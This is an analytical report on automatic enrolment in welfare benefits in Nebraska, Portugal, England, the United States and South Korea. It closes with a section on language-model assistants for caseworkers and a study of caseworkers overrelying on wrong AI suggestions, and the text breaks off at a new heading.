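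Nebraska calls the launch of its Medicaid work rules very successful. Its figures show that 86% of affected applicants met the requirement or qualified for an exclusion and that 93% of existing enrollees kept their cover, according to NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026). The Georgetown Center for Children and Families, which is critical of the policy, used the same early data to count at least 1,090 people whose cover the state had refused or ended (*Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement*, 2026). Among those who lost cover at renewal, 92% had failed to provide information the state asked for. If the two sets of figures cover the same people, about six in every 100 enrollees reviewed lost cover over missing information, and fewer than one in 100 for any other reason.

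Some of the people who sent nothing may have known they did not comply, so the 92% isn't a measure of wrongful exclusions. But 4,434 more applicants failed to get cover for "any other reason", a category the state has not explained and which may include further procedural denials.

Nebraska renewed 2,449 people because they met the activity requirement, 97% of them by earning at least $580 a month. About 70 qualified in other ways, such as study or volunteering. Perhaps few enrollees study or volunteer, but the databases may also miss people who do, and those people may have lost cover. The published data don't include how many of the 2,449 the state approved without asking for proof.

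Exemptions can also be automatic, and they accounted for more of the people who kept their cover than work did: 61% were exempt, mainly as parents or because they were medically frail. After a plant closed in Dawson County, Nebraska exempted everyone who had lived there since 1 February, so an address was enough, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Tracking Nebraska Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements*. Illness is harder to identify from records. Eli McCreary, a 64-year-old in Omaha with diabetes, lung disease and a history of addiction, learned in June that he had kidney cancer. He told NPR that a call centre later said he had lost Medicaid because he wasn't working, and he cancelled a scan. NPR's report does not explain why the state did not exempt him automatically. Slow claims could explain why its records missed his recent cancer diagnosis,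 but probably not his older conditions.

Gonshorowski, the state's Medicaid director, told Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026) that he would judge the process largely by how many people appeal. Counting appeals would probably miss much of the problem. In Arkansas, a third of the people likely to be subject to the rules had heard nothing about them, and people who never took in the first letter are unlikely to appeal. A better test would be to take a random sample of people removed for missing information and find out how many qualified.

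Other states can now run that kind of test before anyone loses cover. On 13 November 2026 CMS offered them an optional delay in enforcing the work requirements. States that accept must still check whether people comply, but they can hold off on refusing or removing those who fail to prove it (KFF, *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements*, 2026). The delay lasts until the end of June 2027, and states have until 11 December 2026 to decide (Galewitz, *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*, 2026). By 20 November four states, including California and Connecticut, planned to use it (Casolo, *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*, 2026). Outsiders may learn less from the delay than the states do, because the results that states must send to CMS separate people who comply from people who are exempt, but do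 not separate those whom the records cleared from those who had to send in proof.

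## Before-and-after counts from automatic schemes in Portugal, England and the United States

Nebraska's figures are an agency's counts of its own results. Most automatic schemes outside American health insurance have no other kind of evidence. Such counts are weak evidence of why a number changed, because governments often widen or advertise a benefit when they automate it. Portugal's discount on electricity bills has this problem, but officials there published enough detail to separate some of the causes.

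### How Portugal's discount became automatic

Portugal created its "social tariff" for electricity in December 2010 and added one for natural gas the next year. The electricity discount has been 33.8% of the regulated price since 2016. In an example in *Tarifa Social* (2024), a leaflet from the energy regulator ERSE, the discount takes €13.50 off a monthly bill of €37.92.

At first, customers had to ask their supplier for the discount, and the supplier checked with the authorities whether they qualified. In November 2014 the government widened eligibility, hoping to reach 500,000 households. A year later only about 20% of potential beneficiaries had the discount, according to Diário da República's *Portaria n.º 178-B/2016* (2016), the ministerial order that set up the automatic system. The government blamed the need to apply, and from 1 July 2016 it removed it. The order describes how the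 matching works:

1. Electricity suppliers authorise the body that manages switches between suppliers to send the energy directorate, DGEG, a list of household customers with a small enough connection. The list gives each customer's name, tax number, address and supply-point code.
2. DGEG passes the list to the tax authority and to social security's computing institute.
3. The tax authority identifies customers whose household income is under the ceiling. Social security identifies those on any of six benefits, such as the minimum income or child benefit.
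4. DGEG sends the names of everyone who qualifies by either route back to the network operators and suppliers.
5. The supplier takes the discount off the next bill.

The supplier has to tell the customer about the discount on or with the bill, and the customer then has 30 days to object. Someone who objects loses any discount already applied, but can change their mind later by writing to the supplier. People can also refuse to have their data checked, which keeps them off the list. DGEG repeats the check every September, so renewals and removals are automatic too.

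A household doesn't need to activate a card, as older New Yorkers did to get SNAP, because the money comes off a bill it already receives. The order also lets officials presume that the address on a person's tax or social security file is their permanent home, so they don't have to ask for proof.

### What the Portuguese counts can show

The Portugal News reported the last figures from before the change. *A Tarifa Social de Energia* (Barros, Leitão and Lopes, 2019), an evaluation by the economy ministry's research office, contains the first figures from after it, and *Tarifa Social de Energia* (Martins, Antunes and colleagues, 2021) contains the later ones.

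| Date | Households with the electricity discount | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | About 85,000 | Press report |
| End of March 2016 | More than 140,000 | Energy regulator |
| Mid-June 2016 | More than 180,000 | Secretary of state for energy |
| June 2016, first automatic list | 691,860 | DGEG |
| December 2016 | 786,598 | DGEG |
| March 2017 | 801,051 | DGEG |
| Mid-2019 | About 776,000 | DGEG |
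| Mid-2020 | About 778,000 | DGEG |

As a share of all household customers, recipients went from 1.32% in 2011 to 13.84% in the third quarter of 2018.

The best-known summary of these results, a rise of "roughly 400%", comes from EIPA's *ASET*, a European Institute of Public Administration web page about the agency that built the data exchange. The page does not give the counts behind the percentage. The rise to the first automatic list is 394% if measured from the regulator's 140,000 in March 2016, 284% from 180,000 in June, and 714% from 85,000 in January. The 284% is almost the same as the 283% that Martins and colleagues report between the second and third quarters of 2016. The starting date matters this much because numbers had already doubled in the six months before the change.

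If the number of households with the discount had kept doubling every six months without automation, it would have reached about 360,000 by December 2016, compared with the actual 787,000. On that generous assumption, the earlier trend explains about 30% of the increase since June. It explains much less of the initial jump, which happened within one quarter.

The income limits are harder to account for, because the same law changed them. *Automatic assignment of the social electricity rate* (2016), published on a news site close to the Left Bloc, the party that proposed automation, said in January that the law would raise the ceiling to €628.83 a month. The final law set it at €5,808 a year for a single person, or €484 a month, plus 50% for each household member without an income. The limits may therefore have risen by less than the article suggested.

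Counting households by type of eligibility avoids this problem. On the first automatic list, 329,504 households qualified because someone received one of the six benefits, and the 2016 law did not change which benefits counted. These households alone outnumbered the 180,000 that had the discount in June by 83%. The gain among people on these benefits was probably larger, since some of the 180,000 had qualified on income.

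The natural gas discount, which has no income route, became automatic on the same day. Martins and colleagues found a similar figure for it, with the number of households receiving it rising by 73% in the next quarter. Gas reaches only about 30% of households, so this is a rough check, but it suggests that automation alone raised enrolment by at least 70% to 80%.

The other 362,356 households on the first electricity list qualified on their tax records alone. Some had probably met the old income test since 2014 without claiming, and others qualified only under the new limits. The published figures do not separate the two groups, so it is unknown how much of the remaining increase comes from automation.

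The same difficulty affects an earlier rise, in 2015. Barros and colleagues put it down to publicity campaigns, while Martins and colleagues link it to the wider eligibility rules of November 2014. The campaigns and the new rules came within a few months of each other, and either explanation fits the counts. Eligibility rules still affect how many people are covered once a scheme is automatic. After Portugal extended the discount to more unemployed people in November 2020, the number of people covered rose by about 14% between the last quarter of 2020 and the first quarter of 2021.

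### Spending, errors and the households in need

Spending figures exaggerate the effect of automation even more than the counts do. Barros and colleagues report that the electricity discount was worth €1.7 million in the second half of 2015 and €37.7 million in the second half of 2016, a 22-fold increase, while the number of households receiving it rose about ninefold over roughly the same period. An accounting change explains part of the difference. Until June 2016, poorer customers got a 20% discount through the tariff and another 13.8% from a separate scheme funded by the state budget. The new law merged them into a single 33.8% discount, which raised tariff spending per household by about two-thirds without lowering anyone's bill.

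Barros and colleagues also found that spending grew most in some inland and southern districts, which they took as a sign that people there had been less likely to know about the discount. That may be right, but not all inland districts fit the pattern. Spending rose 31-fold in Beja, in the rural south, but the two smallest mainland increases were in Castelo Branco and Guarda, which are also rural and inland.

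Automatic matching can also give the discount to the wrong customers. Network companies told the evaluators that some of it might be going to irrigation pumps, restaurants and the shared areas of apartment blocks. One operator had not recorded clearly enough which connections were for household use. DGEG said such cases were becoming less common, but the evaluators did not estimate how many there were. They suggested adding a check on how customers use their electricity to the meter inspections the regulator was already planning.

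The higher average consumption of customers with the discount is weak evidence of these errors, because customers with the discount were already using more than twice as much as others in 2012, when they all had to apply for it. Barros and colleagues think one reason is that many contracts without the discount are for things like stairwell lighting, which use very little. Older people who are at home all day may also use more.

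About 801,000 households had the discount in March 2017. The evaluators compare this with an estimated 960,000 households at risk of poverty and 928,000 that could not keep their homes warm, and conclude that the scheme was reaching much of its intended audience. The comparison doesn't give a take-up rate, because nobody knows how much these three groups overlap. Someone on child benefit can qualify without being poor by the official definition, and a poor household may have no contract in its own name.

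The government still sets the discount each year. The most recent order, *Despacho n.º 12372/2025* (Gabinete da Ministra do Ambiente e Energia, 2025), covers 2026. Spain has a similar discount but kept its application requirement, and faulty software rejected some applicants who qualified.

### Free school meals in England

Portugal could run one match for the whole mainland, but in England local councils have had to build their own. Children there have qualified for free school meals on grounds of low income if their household earned less than £7,400 a year, excluding benefits, and their parents applied. *Improving access to free school meals* (Bryant, Mahdi and Padgett, 2026) reports that about 11% of entitled children, or roughly 215,000, are not registered.

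Sheffield's council has been registering children itself since 2016. It searches welfare records for children who seem to qualify and writes to their families that it will apply on their behalf unless they object. In the first year it registered 1,189 more children.

Schools also receive an extra government payment, the pupil premium, for each registered child. It was £1,480 a year in primary schools and £1,050 in secondary schools when *Auto-enrolment of free school meals* (Bryant, Oxley and colleagues, 2025) reported on the spread of Sheffield's method. Many councils wanted this money as well as the meals for families, especially in areas where the council already feeds every child and a new registration only adds to the school's budget.

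By the end of 2024 Bryant and colleagues had given some support to 74 councils, of which 17 had fully set up the process. Those 17 registered an average of 877 extra children each in the first year. If half of them were in primary school, that brought in about £1.1 million per council. The researchers assume that all 74 councils will match this average, which gives about 65,000 children and £82 million.

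The average of 877 is plausible, since England has about 150 councils responsible for schools and 215,000 unregistered children, or around 1,400 per council. But the 17 councils chose to take part, and may be larger, poorer or more committed than most. The figures are unofficial, and came from councils' communications teams. The researchers who received them also helped the councils and openly campaign for a national scheme, and one works on advocacy at the Food Foundation, a charity. The count may still be right, but extending it to 74 councils probably gives too high a number.

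The count also includes children whose parents would have applied anyway. Figures from two councils, which identified an average of 1,191 children in the first year and 837 in the second, may indicate how many. Bryant and colleagues take these figures as evidence that councils need to repeat the exercise every year, because new families keep missing out. The figures could also mean that the first year cleared most of the backlog, and that many of the 837 belonged to families who would soon have applied.

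A simple before-and-after comparison of registrations would be a worse measure of automation's effect, because any council that automated between 2018 and 2024 would have seen its numbers rise anyway. From 2018 the government let children keep their free meals even if their family's income rose, and the share of pupils registered in England climbed from about 14% to about 25% by 2024.

Automatic enrolment of this kind still takes a lot of work. The 2026 study drew on interviews with 20 council officials and national experts and an analysis of 142 documents. Councils lacked staff and struggled to get data, and their own information-governance teams often doubted that sharing it was legal. "It feels very much like we are trying to do something underhand," one official said in the earlier research. Councils with committed leaders and enough money got past these obstacles, so a child's chance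 of being registered depends partly on where they live. The interviews explain how councils differ, but they can't show how many children each obstacle keeps out.

In June 2025 the government announced that, from September 2026, every child in a household on Universal Credit would qualify for free school meals, however much the family earned. It expected this to make more than 500,000 additional children eligible. The change should make matching simpler, since councils will no longer need to know a family's earnings to decide who qualifies. But the government planned to keep the pupil premium tied to the £7,400 earnings limit, so schools would still need to know which children fall below it, and parents would have little reason to tell them.

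The change also makes future evidence harder to interpret. If a council automated registration in autumn 2026, the rise in registrations would include both newly eligible children and those who had been missing out, the same problem as in Portugal.

### Monthly payments to American families in 2021

The largest automatic scheme of this kind, the advance payments of the US Child Tax Credit, ran for six months. In 2021 Congress raised the credit to $3,600 for each child under six and $3,000 for each older child, and opened the full amount to parents with little or no income. It also told the IRS to pay half in advance, in monthly instalments from July to December.

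The IRS calculated the payments from each family's 2020 tax return, or from the 2019 return if it had not yet processed the newer one. It also used information that non-filers had submitted in 2020 to get stimulus payments. Parents could opt out online. The Treasury expected to pay about 39 million households automatically, covering 88% of the country's children. The first payment, in July, covered nearly 60 million children.

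Congress changed the credit's amount, eligibility rules and method of payment all at once, so the difference between this figure and the number of families who got the credit in 2020 can't be attributed to automation alone. The evidence on accuracy is more useful. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration checked the payments from July to November and found that about 98% had gone to eligible people. The IRS had paid $1.1 billion to 1.5 million taxpayers who should not have received it, but had failed to pay $3.7 billion to 4.1 million who should have. Those 4.1 million were already in the tax system and could claim the money on their next return.

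Earlier returns could also be out of date. A baby born in 2021 was not on a 2020 return, so the parents usually had to wait for the money until they filed in 2022. When separated parents took turns claiming a child, the money could go to the parent who was not entitled to it that year.

### A summer food benefit built on other programmes

Summer EBT, the school-holiday food benefit, gives families $120 per child and began as a permanent programme in 2024. Participating states must enrol children from existing records where they can. Children on SNAP qualify without a new application, as do children whose families have already applied and been approved for free or reduced-price school meals. In January 2024 the US Department of Agriculture expected the programme to reach close to 21 million children that summer.

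That is a forecast, and even a final count of children enrolled would overstate how many benefited. The benefit comes on a payment card and the money expires after about four months, so a family gets nothing from a card sent to an old address. In Louisiana's Medicaid scheme, families used only about half of the cards the state sent.

About a quarter of states did not take part in 2024, and children there got no benefit from the scheme, however good the records were. The number of children enrolled nationally therefore depends on state governments' decisions as well as on how well the matching works.

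### People who appear in no record

None of these counts includes people the matching misses, because each scheme starts from a list, and someone who is not on it is not recorded as refused or removed.

For the Child Tax Credit, the list consisted of tax filers. The Treasury estimated in 2021 that at least 2.3 million children were in families that had not filed a recent return. Many of these families had incomes too low to be required to file, so the records were least complete for the people the larger credit was most meant to help. The government set up a simplified form for them, but in the California trials, messages persuaded few extra people to file. Food-assistance records could help identify non-filers, but the IRS could not use them to pay people.

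Universal provision can create the same gap. Many American schools in poor areas give free meals to all their pupils and no longer collect a form from each family. Without those forms, a low-income child who is not on SNAP or another listed programme may not appear in any record that Summer EBT can use, in which case the parents have to apply. English councils that feed every child face a similar problem, because parents there have less reason to register for the means-tested meal.

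Families in England whose immigration status bars them from most benefits can still qualify for free school meals if their income is low enough. Councils will not find them by searching benefit records. They can reach them through schools or charities, but that takes the kind of personal help automation was supposed to replace.

Portugal's starting list contains everyone with a household electricity contract, which is much broader than a list of benefit claimants but leaves out tenants whose landlord holds the contract. A missing or incorrect tax number can also prevent a match, and the 2016 order requires the customer to correct this by sending the supplier a form. Public employees whose child benefit came through their employer's payroll, outside the social security system, also had to supply a certificate.

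At the end of 2021, about 0.1% of the people covered by the electricity discount had got it by applying. The matching may miss very few people, or those it misses may rarely know that they can apply. To find out, officials could sample low-income households through sources other than the supplier lists, such as food banks or health centres, and check how many qualify.

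## Searching records for households in crisis: South Korea

South Korea's welfare ministry searches records for signs that a household is in trouble, such as unpaid bills, and asks local officials to find out what the household needs. The government started the system in late 2015, after a mother and her two daughters in Songpa, a district of Seoul, died by suicide in 2014. Portugal's matching starts with a list of customers and checks which of them qualify for one discount. The South Korean search looks for hardship instead, so it can find people who have never claimed anything, but it also finds many who do not qualify for the benefits on offer.

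### From an unpaid bill to a visit

The ministry uses 47 kinds of data from 21 institutions (Park, 2026, *Number of People Identified and Supported in Welfare Blind Spots Increases 44-Fold*). They include disconnected power or water and arrears on loans, phone bills and health insurance. The ministry used 44 kinds in late 2023, when the National Assembly passed a law letting it add unpaid management fees in officetels, which are buildings that combine flats and offices (Asia Business Daily, *Discovering Vulnerable Households Through Future Office-tel Management Fee Arrears Information*).

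Several times a year the ministry analyses the data and sends each community centre a list of households to check. A team of four to eight officials in each neighbourhood then phones, writes to or visits them. If a household seems to qualify for a public benefit, the officials can help it apply. If not, they try to put it in touch with a private welfare service.

*Field Officials Overburdened in 'Crisis Household Detection' to Prevent Welfare Blind Spots*, an Asia Business Daily article, describes a visit by its reporter and two officials to a woman in her eighties in Gwanak, in southern Seoul. She had needed surgery for pancreatic cancer and could not pay the hospital. The district's search for households in crisis found her, and she got emergency help with the bill. She was already receiving Basic Livelihood Security, Korea's main means-tested assistance for people in poverty, so a search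 for people missing out on that benefit would not have found her.

### Who got help in 2025

Park reports the ministry's figures for 2025, which divide the people it flagged as follows. The last row and the percentages are calculated from the ministry's totals.

| | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,370,000 | 100% |
| Received public services, such as Basic Livelihood Security | 298,000 | 22% |
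| Received private aid | 579,000 | 42% |
| No recorded help | About 493,000 | 36% |

The ministry puts the share who got help at 63.9%, the highest since the system began, and says the number helped has risen 44-fold in ten years. That comparison starts from about 20,000 people in 2015, which covers only the few weeks or months after the launch, so the growth since the first full year must be smaller.

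Private organisations supplied about two-thirds of the help, and the 63.9% rate appears to count a monthly benefit and a single donation equally. The rate also varies a lot between regions, with 94.8% in Sejong and 89.8% in South Chungcheong, although all regions share the same national benefit rules. Local offices may differ in the help they can arrange or in what they record as help.

The figures have no comparison group either. Some of the 298,000 would have applied for a public service without a call or a visit, just as about one in five successful claimants in the British letter trial would have applied anyway. A local office could find out how many by choosing at random whom to visit first, as the Belgian insurer did with its letters.

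Officials approved Basic Livelihood Security for only 4.3% of the people identified from 2016 to 2021, according to Hyon Joo Lee's *Application-Requirementism* (2026), a brief published by KIHASA, the state's social policy research institute. Lee took the number from a Korean campaign group's press release. It isn't directly comparable with the 22%, which counts every public service rather than one benefit. If 4.3% still held in 2025, about 59,000 people would have joined Basic Livelihood Security, and the other 239,000 or so people helped would have received some other public service.

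### Why being found does not mean qualifying

An unpaid electricity bill is evidence that someone is short of money this month, but eligibility for Basic Livelihood Security depends on a household's "countable income", which includes an amount for what it owns as well as what it earns. A delivery driver who has lost most of his work may be months behind on his rent and still own a van that puts him over the limit. The system would be right to flag him, but he would not qualify under the benefit's rules.

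Officials built the British Pension Credit list from the benefit's own rules, yet it initially led to successful claims only 37% of the time. The Korean list is not based on any estimate of eligibility, so a low approval rate is not surprising.

The 4.3% is not a take-up rate, since most of the other 95.7% probably did not qualify. Some may already have been on the benefit, like the woman in Gwanak, and others will have refused help or never answered the door. Measuring take-up requires knowing how many people qualified and still went without, which neither percentage shows.

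The system does give a rough measure of hardship that the rules leave out. Some KIHASA researchers think this exclusion is the larger problem. *『보건복지포럼』3월호 발간*, KIHASA's press release for a March 2026 journal issue on the subject, reports the view that finding people achieves little without enough money to give them.

### Around a hundred households per official

Even people who qualify need an official to reach them. Asia Business Daily obtained ministry figures on how many households each visiting-team member had to check. Dividing the number of flagged households by this caseload gives the approximate number of officials.

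| Year | Households flagged | Per official | Officials (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 633,100 | 66.3 | 9,500 |
| 2020 | 1,098,100 | 94.1 | 11,700 |
| 2021 | 1,339,900 | 113.4 | 11,800 |
| 2022 | 1,208,000 | 95.3 | 12,700 |

Between 2019 and 2022 the lists grew by 91% and the teams by about a third. The figure of 95 households a year per official, or about two a week, understates the pressure on the teams, because the ministry sent out its lists in six batches a year and the teams had other duties. One official in Seoul described having a month or two to investigate 100 households. The load was also uneven, with 218 households per official in Jeju and 193 in Ulsan.

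Jeju and Ulsan nonetheless had two of the highest rates of help in the country in 2025, at 75% and 80%. Staffing may have improved there since 2022. Busy offices may also be able to raise their rates by making quick referrals, in which case the rate is a poor measure of how thoroughly staff looked into cases.

Officials gave other reasons for not reaching people. Many of those on the lists are day labourers who are out during office hours. Poorer families often live in subdivided houses with a street number but no number for each flat. Officials can leave a notice on the door, but many people don't want their neighbours to see it. Jeong Soon-dul, a professor of social welfare at Ewha Womans University, said the data are also about two months old when they arrive, and a household's situation can change a lot in that time.

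The search can fail completely when a household's registered address is wrong. Another mother and two daughters, who died in Suwon in 2022, had not registered where they lived. In June 2026 the ministry still had about 3,000 unresolved cases from the lists up to April, including people officials could not find, and it planned home visits with local governments that month. Seok Jae-eun, a professor of social welfare at Hallym University, told Asia Business Daily that tenants or neighbours often know the signs of a household in crisis, and she recommended searching through the local community. Gwanak had tried this with estate agents and brought about 20 households into the welfare system in a few months. That is a tiny number compared with the more than a million on the national list, but estate agents may notice people whom the records miss.

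### The argument over applications

In August 2025 President Lee Jae-myung called the requirement to apply for benefits "a very cruel system" and said that people were dying because they had not applied. He argued that the government already had enough information about everyone, and that it could pay benefits to all and have those who did not need them return the money.

Lee, the KIHASA researcher, disagrees, pointing to the causes of the deaths. In the Songpa case these included illness, debt, lost income and a rule that counted relatives' duty to support the family. Paying benefits automatically under the same rules would not have removed any of them. But Lee's own summary of a 2025 case in Iksan, where a mother and daughter died, includes benefits that stopped because of a job and a poor understanding of the rules. Better use of records might have helped there.

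Lee also cites a survey of people below the poverty line who were not on Basic Livelihood Security. The most common reason for not applying, given by 19.3%, was that the criteria were so strict that respondents expected to be rejected. Only 1.9% had not heard of the programme, and 1.3% said applying was too complicated. Lee concludes that strict and confusing rules matter more than forms.

This is good evidence against the idea that the form alone keeps people out, but weaker evidence against automation. The survey doesn't separate people who were right that they would fail to qualify from people who were wrong. Those who were wrong would gain from a system that worked out their entitlement, just as some British pensioners might who assume that owning a home rules them out. An OECD survey that Lee quotes also suggests that such a system could help. Among Koreans who doubted they could get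 public benefits when they needed them, 74% gave uncertainty about whether they qualified as a reason. The uncertainty is understandable, since Korea has 372 central government programmes and 4,344 local ones.

Lee's better argument for keeping applications is that they establish who is responsible. If a man applies in March and hears nothing until August, the dated form proves that he asked, that the office was late and that it owes him an answer. If the state is supposed to find him and does not, he has no refusal to appeal and may never learn that he qualified. An application also records who supplied which facts, which matters when a payment turns out to be wrong. Under the president's idea of paying first and settling up later, a recipient could have to repay money because of an official's mistake.

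How much this counts against automation depends on the benefit. A payment to every new parent doesn't depend on income, and registering the birth already creates a dated record that names the child. Means-tested benefits are harder to automate because Korean records don't fully capture shares, untaxed income or a person's capacity for work, and much of what they do contain is out of date. Lee points out that the government gave its 2020 emergency payments to everyone partly because its data were not good enough to target them. *탈신청주의를 위한 데이터 측면에서의 검토 사항*, by 이 (2026), also lists money from relatives and sudden crises as gaps, and recommends simplifying the rules for poverty assistance before automating it.

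Some of Lee's other points have less evidence to support them. Lee argues that applying teaches people what a benefit is for, and cites a study in which richer families spent more on childcare after it became free for everyone. That study did not compare people who applied with people who did not. The evidence that automated decisions leave people feeling powerless comes from interviews with 14 Swedish job seekers.

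The brief gives Lee's own view, and others at the institute want to go further. 노 (2026), in *복지급여 자동화에 이르는 몇 가지 경로*, argues for automatic payment because of how having to ask for help affects people. A woman raising several children while deep in debt told 노 that she was grateful for credit cards because they never asked her anything. She had been explaining her situation to relatives, friends and the community centre whenever she needed money.

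김, 오 and 최 (2026), in *탈신청주의의 네 가지 모형 검토*, distinguish four models for moving away from benefit applications by who is covered (people who have signed up, or the whole population) and what they get (a notice, or the money). Korea is closest to the model that sends notices to people who have signed up. They argue that automatic payments covering the whole population should do most to reduce non-take-up and stigma, but also carry the greatest risks to privacy and of having to recover payments made in error.

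Korea's notices come from welfare membership, a scheme that began in 2021. At first it checked members' income and assets only when they joined, so it could miss people who became poor later. Starting in 2026, the ministry checks twice a year. In June it expected to notify about 530,000 households, according to *South Koreans can now receive regular welfare service alerts through membership program* (Lee Tae-hyung, 2026). Notified households must still apply, and an official must still assess them.

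### What has become law

The ministry took its plan to the cabinet on 12 May 2026, after more deaths. Asia Business Daily's *No Need to Apply... "Lee Jaemyung-Style Proactive Welfare" Takes Care of You* describes the main parts:

- Registering a birth will trigger the child allowance, the parental benefit and a voucher for newborns.
- For the basic pension and the disability pension, officials will treat information the government holds as an application, then check whether the person qualifies.
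- Officials will be able to apply on behalf of a household in urgent need without its consent if it includes a child or someone with a developmental disability. Until now they could do this only in exceptional cases, such as mental incapacity.
- The search for households in crisis will look for sudden changes in the use of electricity or water, where before it waited for three months of unpaid bills.
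- The government will gradually add to the roughly 24,000 welfare officials in local offices and review the asset limits.

The plan also addresses part of Lee's worry about errors. An official who applies for a household in this way will not have to recover any overpayment, which should make officials more willing to act. But the household also needs protection if the money turns out not to be due.

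On 1 October 2026 the National Assembly passed six laws to carry out the changes to child payments and pensions (신 2026, *아동수당·부모급여·첫만남이용권 자동 지급…공포 3개월 후 시행*). They take effect three months after promulgation, so automatic payment can't begin under them before January 2027 and has no results yet.

The reform starts with the payments that are easiest to automate. Few parents probably miss out on these now, since they already deal with officials when they register a birth. The families whose deaths started the debate needed means-tested support, help with medical costs or debt relief, and people will still have to apply for most of that.

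Automatic enrolment in the basic pension would raise its take-up rate, but it would not raise the total income of pensioners who also receive the livelihood benefit, the cash part of Basic Livelihood Security. Korea counts the whole basic pension as income when it calculates that benefit, so a pensioner on both has her livelihood benefit cut by the amount of her pension a month later. *The Basic Pension That Is Given and Then Taken Away* (Ahn, 2026) reports a campaign coalition's claim that more of these pensioners are choosing not to apply for the basic pension at all.

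The child payments have also run short of money. In late November 2026, benefits for parents of children under two were arriving late across the country because births had risen faster than expected and drained the budgets, according to Lee Seung-ku (2026), in *Child care benefits delayed across Korea as birth rate rebound drains budget*. These parents had already claimed, so removing the claim form would not have sped up their payments.

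## AI assistants for caseworkers and claimants

After officials find a household that may be missing out on benefits, someone has to work out what it qualifies for and help it apply. In South Korea, a welfare official does this, with around a hundred households to check. In the United States, the job often falls to a caseworker at a nonprofit, who may need to know the rules of a dozen programmes. Developers now offer these caseworkers, and sometimes claimants, assistants built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

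Most studies of these tools measure whether answers are correct or whether people use the tool, and very few measure whether anyone received a benefit as a result.

### How an assistant finds its answer

A general chatbot can draw on any of the text it learned from, so it might give a caseworker in California the Medicaid rules for Texas. Nava Labs, a philanthropically funded division of the US company Nava, built an assistant for caseworkers that answers only from official documents its staff have chosen. Nava PBC's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot* and the researchers who evaluated the tool describe the process:

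1. Staff collect the policy documents that caseworkers already train on, and software cuts them into short passages.
2. A caseworker types a question, and the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning.
3. The language model writes a plain-language answer from those passages and lists the paragraphs it used.
4. Ordinary software copies those paragraphs word for word from the original document and shows them under the answer, with a link.

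Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Nava also instructs the model to admit that it doesn't know when the documents don't cover a question.

The model never writes the quotations, so it can't invent one. But it can misread a genuine passage, the search can pick the wrong passage, or the manual can be out of date. Caseworkers can catch some of these mistakes by reading the quotations, if they have time.

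### A test with simulated suggestions

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how much an AI assistant's suggestions help. Between May and July 2025, they recruited 125 nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles with about four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP in California.

To get realistic but difficult questions, the researchers used federal audit data to find the mistakes that agency staff often make on SNAP cases. They had GPT-4 draft questions about these mistakes, then asked experienced SNAP auditors to revise the questions and agree on the answers. One question is whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. An older client on disability or retirement benefits can, but a 40-year-old without a disability can't.

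The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to answer the questions alone and 94 to see a suggestion with every question. The suggestions appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing, but the researchers had generated correct and wrong answers in advance with two versions of GPT-4o. They randomly varied how many wrong suggestions each person saw, from none to 21, so accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%. This range makes the results useful even though newer models make fewer mistakes.

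| Suggestions | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of suggestions (calculated) | Average accuracy of caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49% |
| Low quality (53–73% correct) | 26 | 63% | 57% |
| Medium quality (80–93% correct) | 17 | 87% | 73% |
| High quality (96–100% correct) | 51 | 98% | 76% |

Caseworkers working alone got half the questions wrong, but they did much better than random guessing, which would have scored 20% to 25%. Even low-quality suggestions helped on average, and better ones helped more. But caseworkers also fell further short of the better suggestions, scoring 6 points below the suggestions in the low-quality group and 22 points below them in the high-quality group. The three-point difference between the last two groups could easily be due to chance.

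### What a wrong suggestion does

The averages don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions that some participants saw with a wrong suggestion, and sorted them by how well caseworkers answered them without suggestions. The table shows the share of caseworkers who answered correctly.

| Questions | Alone | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Suggestion accuracy needed to break even (calculated) |
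|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut the share of correct answers from 75% to 30%, so more than half of the people who would have been right on their own were wrong after seeing it. Relying on a suggestion when one's own judgement would have been better is called overreliance.

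The last column shows how often suggestions must be correct before they do more good than harm. If p is the share that are correct, then

caseworkers' accuracy with help = p × accuracy with a correct suggestion + (1 − p) × accuracy with a wrong one

For easy questions, this equals the 75% that caseworkers got right alone when p is about 81%. A tool that is right 75% of the time would therefore make caseworkers worse at easy questions, but much better at questions they mostly can't answer alone. The calculation assumes that people follow an unreliable tool as readily as a reliable one. That seems roughly true here, since Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in how often participants agreed with better and worse suggestions.

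The figures for easy questions need some caution. There were only four of them, and the researchers labelled questions as easy because caseworkers without help had done well on them. Some of that success was probably luck, which would make the harm look larger than it is. Bad luck on the hard questions would likewise exaggerate the gain there.

Every participant saw three questions that avoid this problem, because the researchers chose them before knowing how anyone would do. Participants answered 58% of these correctly without help, 82% with a correct suggestion and 25% with a wrong one, so the harm from wrong suggestions is still large.

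Caseworkers could not judge how accurate the suggestions were. Those who saw suggestions estimated on average that about three-quarters were correct, but their estimates were almost unrelated to the true share (a correlation of 0.04). The best predictor of whether a caseworker would accept the next suggestion was how often they had accepted earlier ones. Many developers rely on a trained person to stop wrong answers from reaching clients, which Gosciak and colleagues gave as one reason for studying caseworkers. Their results suggest that caseworkers would stop only some of the wrong answers.

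The experiment also counts every wrong answer equally, although the consequences differ. A claimant may waste time on a failed application if a caseworker wrongly tells her that she qualifies, but if he wrongly tells her that she doesn't, she may never apply, and no agency will have a record of refusing her.

Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility. The break-even figures instead support using it for questions caseworkers can't answer themselves. These two rules conflict when a question is both hard and important, as many eligibility questions are. Caseworkers would then probably do best to use the assistant to find the relevant passage and read it themselves.

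### Correct suggestions that people ignored

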